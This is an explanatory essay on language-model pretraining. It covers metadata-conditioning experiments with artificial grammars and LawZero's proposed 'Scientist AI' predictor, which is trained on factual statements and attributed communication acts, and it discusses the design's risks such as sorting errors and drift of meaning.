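Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues studied the problem with artificial grammars in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025). A program built each sequence in five steps, replacing every symbol with two or three others at each step. For each step it picked one of two sets of rules at random, which gives 32 possible grammars. The label identified the rules the program had used for the first step, the first three or all five. Half of the training sequences had a blank in place of the label.

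The researchers then gave the models the beginnings of new sequences, without labels, and measured how often they completed them grammatically.

| Steps described by the label | First 5 symbols given | First 10 | First 25 | First 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

To explain this, Higuchi and colleagues split the prediction into two tasks. If x is the beginning of the sequence, y the continuation and j the label, then

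p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, j) p(j | x), summed over all labels j

A model that sees the label can more easily learn how each grammar continues a sequence, p(y | x, j), but it gets less practice at working out the grammar from the sequence, p(j | x). After five symbols, probes on the models trained with three or five steps labelled identified the rules only about as well as chance. With a longer beginning, the model can infer the grammar more easily and then use what it learned from the labels.

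This explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. A model that can't infer the grammar should have a higher log loss on unlabelled sequences, yet the losses of all four models were within 0.0005 of each other at every position measured. Higuchi and colleagues suggest that better knowledge of each grammar makes up for worse inference of which one applies, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if the two effects cancelled so exactly at every position.

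The grammars help explain why Fan and colleagues found a benefit only with worked examples, which give the model more evidence of the kind of text it should produce. Many real questions are a single sentence, with nothing to show what kind of source should answer.

### Factual statements and communication acts

A model given a page's address has more information, but it is still trained to predict the page's text. LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in 2025, proposes also changing what the model predicts. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe the design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their main aim is to make AI safe by building a model that understands the world without picking up goals from the people who wrote its training text.

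Before training, a program would rewrite the whole corpus as two kinds of records. A factual statement reports a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven result. Everything else becomes a communication act, which records that somebody said something, with the source and date. These three examples adapt sentences from the paper and from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a shorter explanation for general readers.

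| Original sentence | Record used in training | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| "The average temperature in Zagreb in 2024 was 55.9 °F", from verified measurements | The same sentence, as a factual statement | Nothing |
| "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward", from a flat-Earth website | In 2025, the Flat Earth Society's website claimed that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward | Whether the Earth is accelerating upward |
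| "Red is the best color" | Yoshua Bengio said "Red is the best color" | Whether he prefers red |

The flat-Earth record is true because it correctly reports who made the claim, even though the claim is false. Source labels like this turn a corpus full of errors into true statements about who said what. The truth of each disputed claim is a latent variable that the model must estimate from the other records.

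### A different training target

Instead of matching the frequencies of words in the corpus, as a next-word predictor does, LawZero's predictor would take a statement y and a context x, and estimate

P₀(y | x, D)

Here D is the full set of records and P₀ is the prior, which assigns a probability to every possible account of how the world works before the model sees any records. Simpler accounts get higher probabilities. The result is the Bayesian posterior, the probability an ideal reasoner would give to y after starting from P₀ and seeing all the records. The training penalty would be zero only when the model's answers matched this posterior.

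Suppose seven sources say that a ship sailed in May and three say June. A next-word predictor with no other information gives "May" a probability of 70%. But if May and June were equally likely beforehand, and each source is independent and right 70% of the time, the odds that the ship sailed in May are (0.7/0.3)⁷⁻³, or about 30 to 1, which is a probability of 97%.

If the seven sources had all copied one earlier report, they would count as a single source against three. The odds would fall to (0.7/0.3)¹⁻³, and the probability to 16%. The next-word predictor would still assign 70%. An ideal reasoner would have to work out from the records how accurate the sources are and who copied whom. The names and dates attached to each communication act would help.

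A language model learns p(x), the distribution of texts, while LawZero's predictor would learn about w, the state of the world. The mathematics also includes variables that represent which statements get recorded, so the predictor could in principle allow for a diarist who seldom mentions dry days. The diaries alone still wouldn't let it tell apart the two towns with identical diaries, so it would have to rely on its prior.

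Nobody can calculate this posterior exactly, so the design adds a second trained model, the Explainer, which generates possible explanations for each record. If the record is that a harbour master wrote "The ship sailed in May", one explanation could be that it did, and another that the harbour master had misread a log. One of the explanations must always be that the claim is true. The predictor assigns each explanation a probability and learns from how well the explanations account for the records.

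Users could still ask what a person would write by phrasing the question as a communication act, and they would get much the same answer as a language model gives. They would use the factual form to ask what is true.

### Who decides what is a fact

People would have to design the program that sorts the records, and the sorting rules are strict. In a talk on the project, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) classified even the claims in scientific papers as communication acts. This would prevent the designers from building the current scientific consensus into the model as fact, and let the model weigh competing theories against the measurements.

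LawZero's own examples are less strict. The paper lists "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact, and the shorter explanation gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement. Both are true, but they are conclusions people drew from many measurements, not direct measurements or proofs. If the rule admits them, someone must decide which other conclusions are equally secure. Even a thermometer reading usually reaches a corpus because someone reported it, so whether the designers treat it as a measurement or as a claim about a measurement depends on how much they trust the report.

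A related worry is that the sorting takes sides on moral and other contested questions. Bengio and colleagues reply that people who disagree about whether torture is wrong can still agree that a particular person said it is. Their accuracy argument covers only statements with a definite truth value, and they don't promise that the model would find the right moral view.

### Sorting errors

If the program mistakenly files a real measurement as somebody's claim, the predictor loses some evidence but can still conclude that the claim is true. Filing a false claim as a fact does more damage. Every factual record is true by assumption in the mathematics, so the ideal predictor gives the false claim a probability of 1, and no other evidence can lower it.

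The error would also distort the predictor's estimates of how reliable its sources are. Suppose it starts with even odds that a medical website is careful (right 90% of the time) or careless (right 50% of the time). The site correctly rejects three popular beliefs. If the records contain the correct facts, the odds that the site is careful rise to 0.9³ : 0.5³, or about 6 to 1. If the program has filed the three beliefs as facts, the odds fall to 0.1³ : 0.5³, or 1 to 125, and the predictor will then treat the site as less reliable on other subjects too.

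Bengio and colleagues expect such errors to be rare. They recommend checking the data and having the predictor express more uncertainty or decline to answer when the stakes are high. They also have the program treat a record as a communication act by default, which makes the more harmful error less likely. But a predictor that has learned a falsehood as fact won't be uncertain about it, so declining to answer when unsure gives little protection here.

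An attacker could exploit this by getting a false statement filed as a fact. When an audience member raised this problem, Bengio answered that the program would use the factual form only for data known to be true. He said developers would also have to secure the collection process, for example by checking that a page came from the site it names. The paper acknowledges that the design doesn't rule out attacks on the sorting program.

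### Scarce facts and the meaning of "true"

Outside mathematics and the sciences, nearly all text would become communication acts. Bengio said in the talk that there would not be much training data in the factual form. The Explainer is meant to make up for this shortage. Whenever the predictor is given the fact that someone claimed X, it must also estimate whether X is true, which trains it to use the factual form on every subject people write about. But it isn't given the correct answers, so on a disputed point of history, the only check is how well the estimate fits the other records.

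The claim that the predictor will be accurate therefore rests on the assumption that statements in the factual form keep their intended meaning on subjects where the model has seen few or no verified facts. Bengio and colleagues say they have not proved this. They also assume that, with enough data and computing power, training brings the model close to the posterior on the questions people ask.

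The label's meaning could drift from truth towards consensus. For measurements and proofs, "X is true" and "careful people agree that X" nearly always go together, so a model could learn either meaning from the verified facts. The two meanings give different answers on shared misconceptions, but the verified facts may not cover those. Probes meant to detect truth inside existing models have the same problem.

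Bengio and colleagues reply that facts explain more than opinions do. If a compound is poisonous, that one fact accounts for warnings in many languages, hospital records and laboratory results, whereas a model that only tracked who said what would need a separate explanation for each. An unintended meaning should fit this evidence less well and so make it harder to compress.

This argument is strong where the records include measurements or where errors are scattered. It is weaker when many people share a false belief, because that belief also gives a short explanation of many texts, as the consistent false rule did in the arithmetic experiments. Bengio and colleagues could answer that their predictor would also consider the explanation that many people made the same mistake, but it would still need some evidence to prefer that explanation.

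The design also relies on using the same words for a claim and the corresponding fact, so that what the model learns about one carries over to the other. This could help the factual form spread to new subjects, but it could also make a claim seem truer just because many people repeat it. The tag experiment gives some reason to worry about this, since the model partly absorbed definitions with the unreliable tag even though doing so made its answers slightly worse. LawZero's predictor might not share this weakness, because it would have a different training target.

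When Bengio was asked which part of the plan might be hardest, he named this drift in meaning and said he could not completely rule it out. The paper suggests tests for it, such as asking about the same claim in the factual form and as a communication act, in different wordings and languages, and alongside statements that contradict it.

### No full-scale system yet

Bengio and colleagues don't report training a predictor. They list what the sorting program must achieve but don't give a finished method for it. Their accuracy argument describes what happens as data and computing power grow without limit. The outside critique *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* argues that the method would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons.

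LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to its work, giving the project much more money than before. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as under construction, and no full-scale version appears to exist.

Bengio and colleagues plan to train the predictor from scratch, but suggest that fine-tuning an existing language model on the two kinds of record, with the new training target, could provide early evidence. The corpus of text up to 1913 would suit such a test. Researchers could label the 1887 measurements as facts and the textbooks as claims, then check whether the predictor assigns a lower probability to the ether's existence than an ordinary language model trained on the same pages does.
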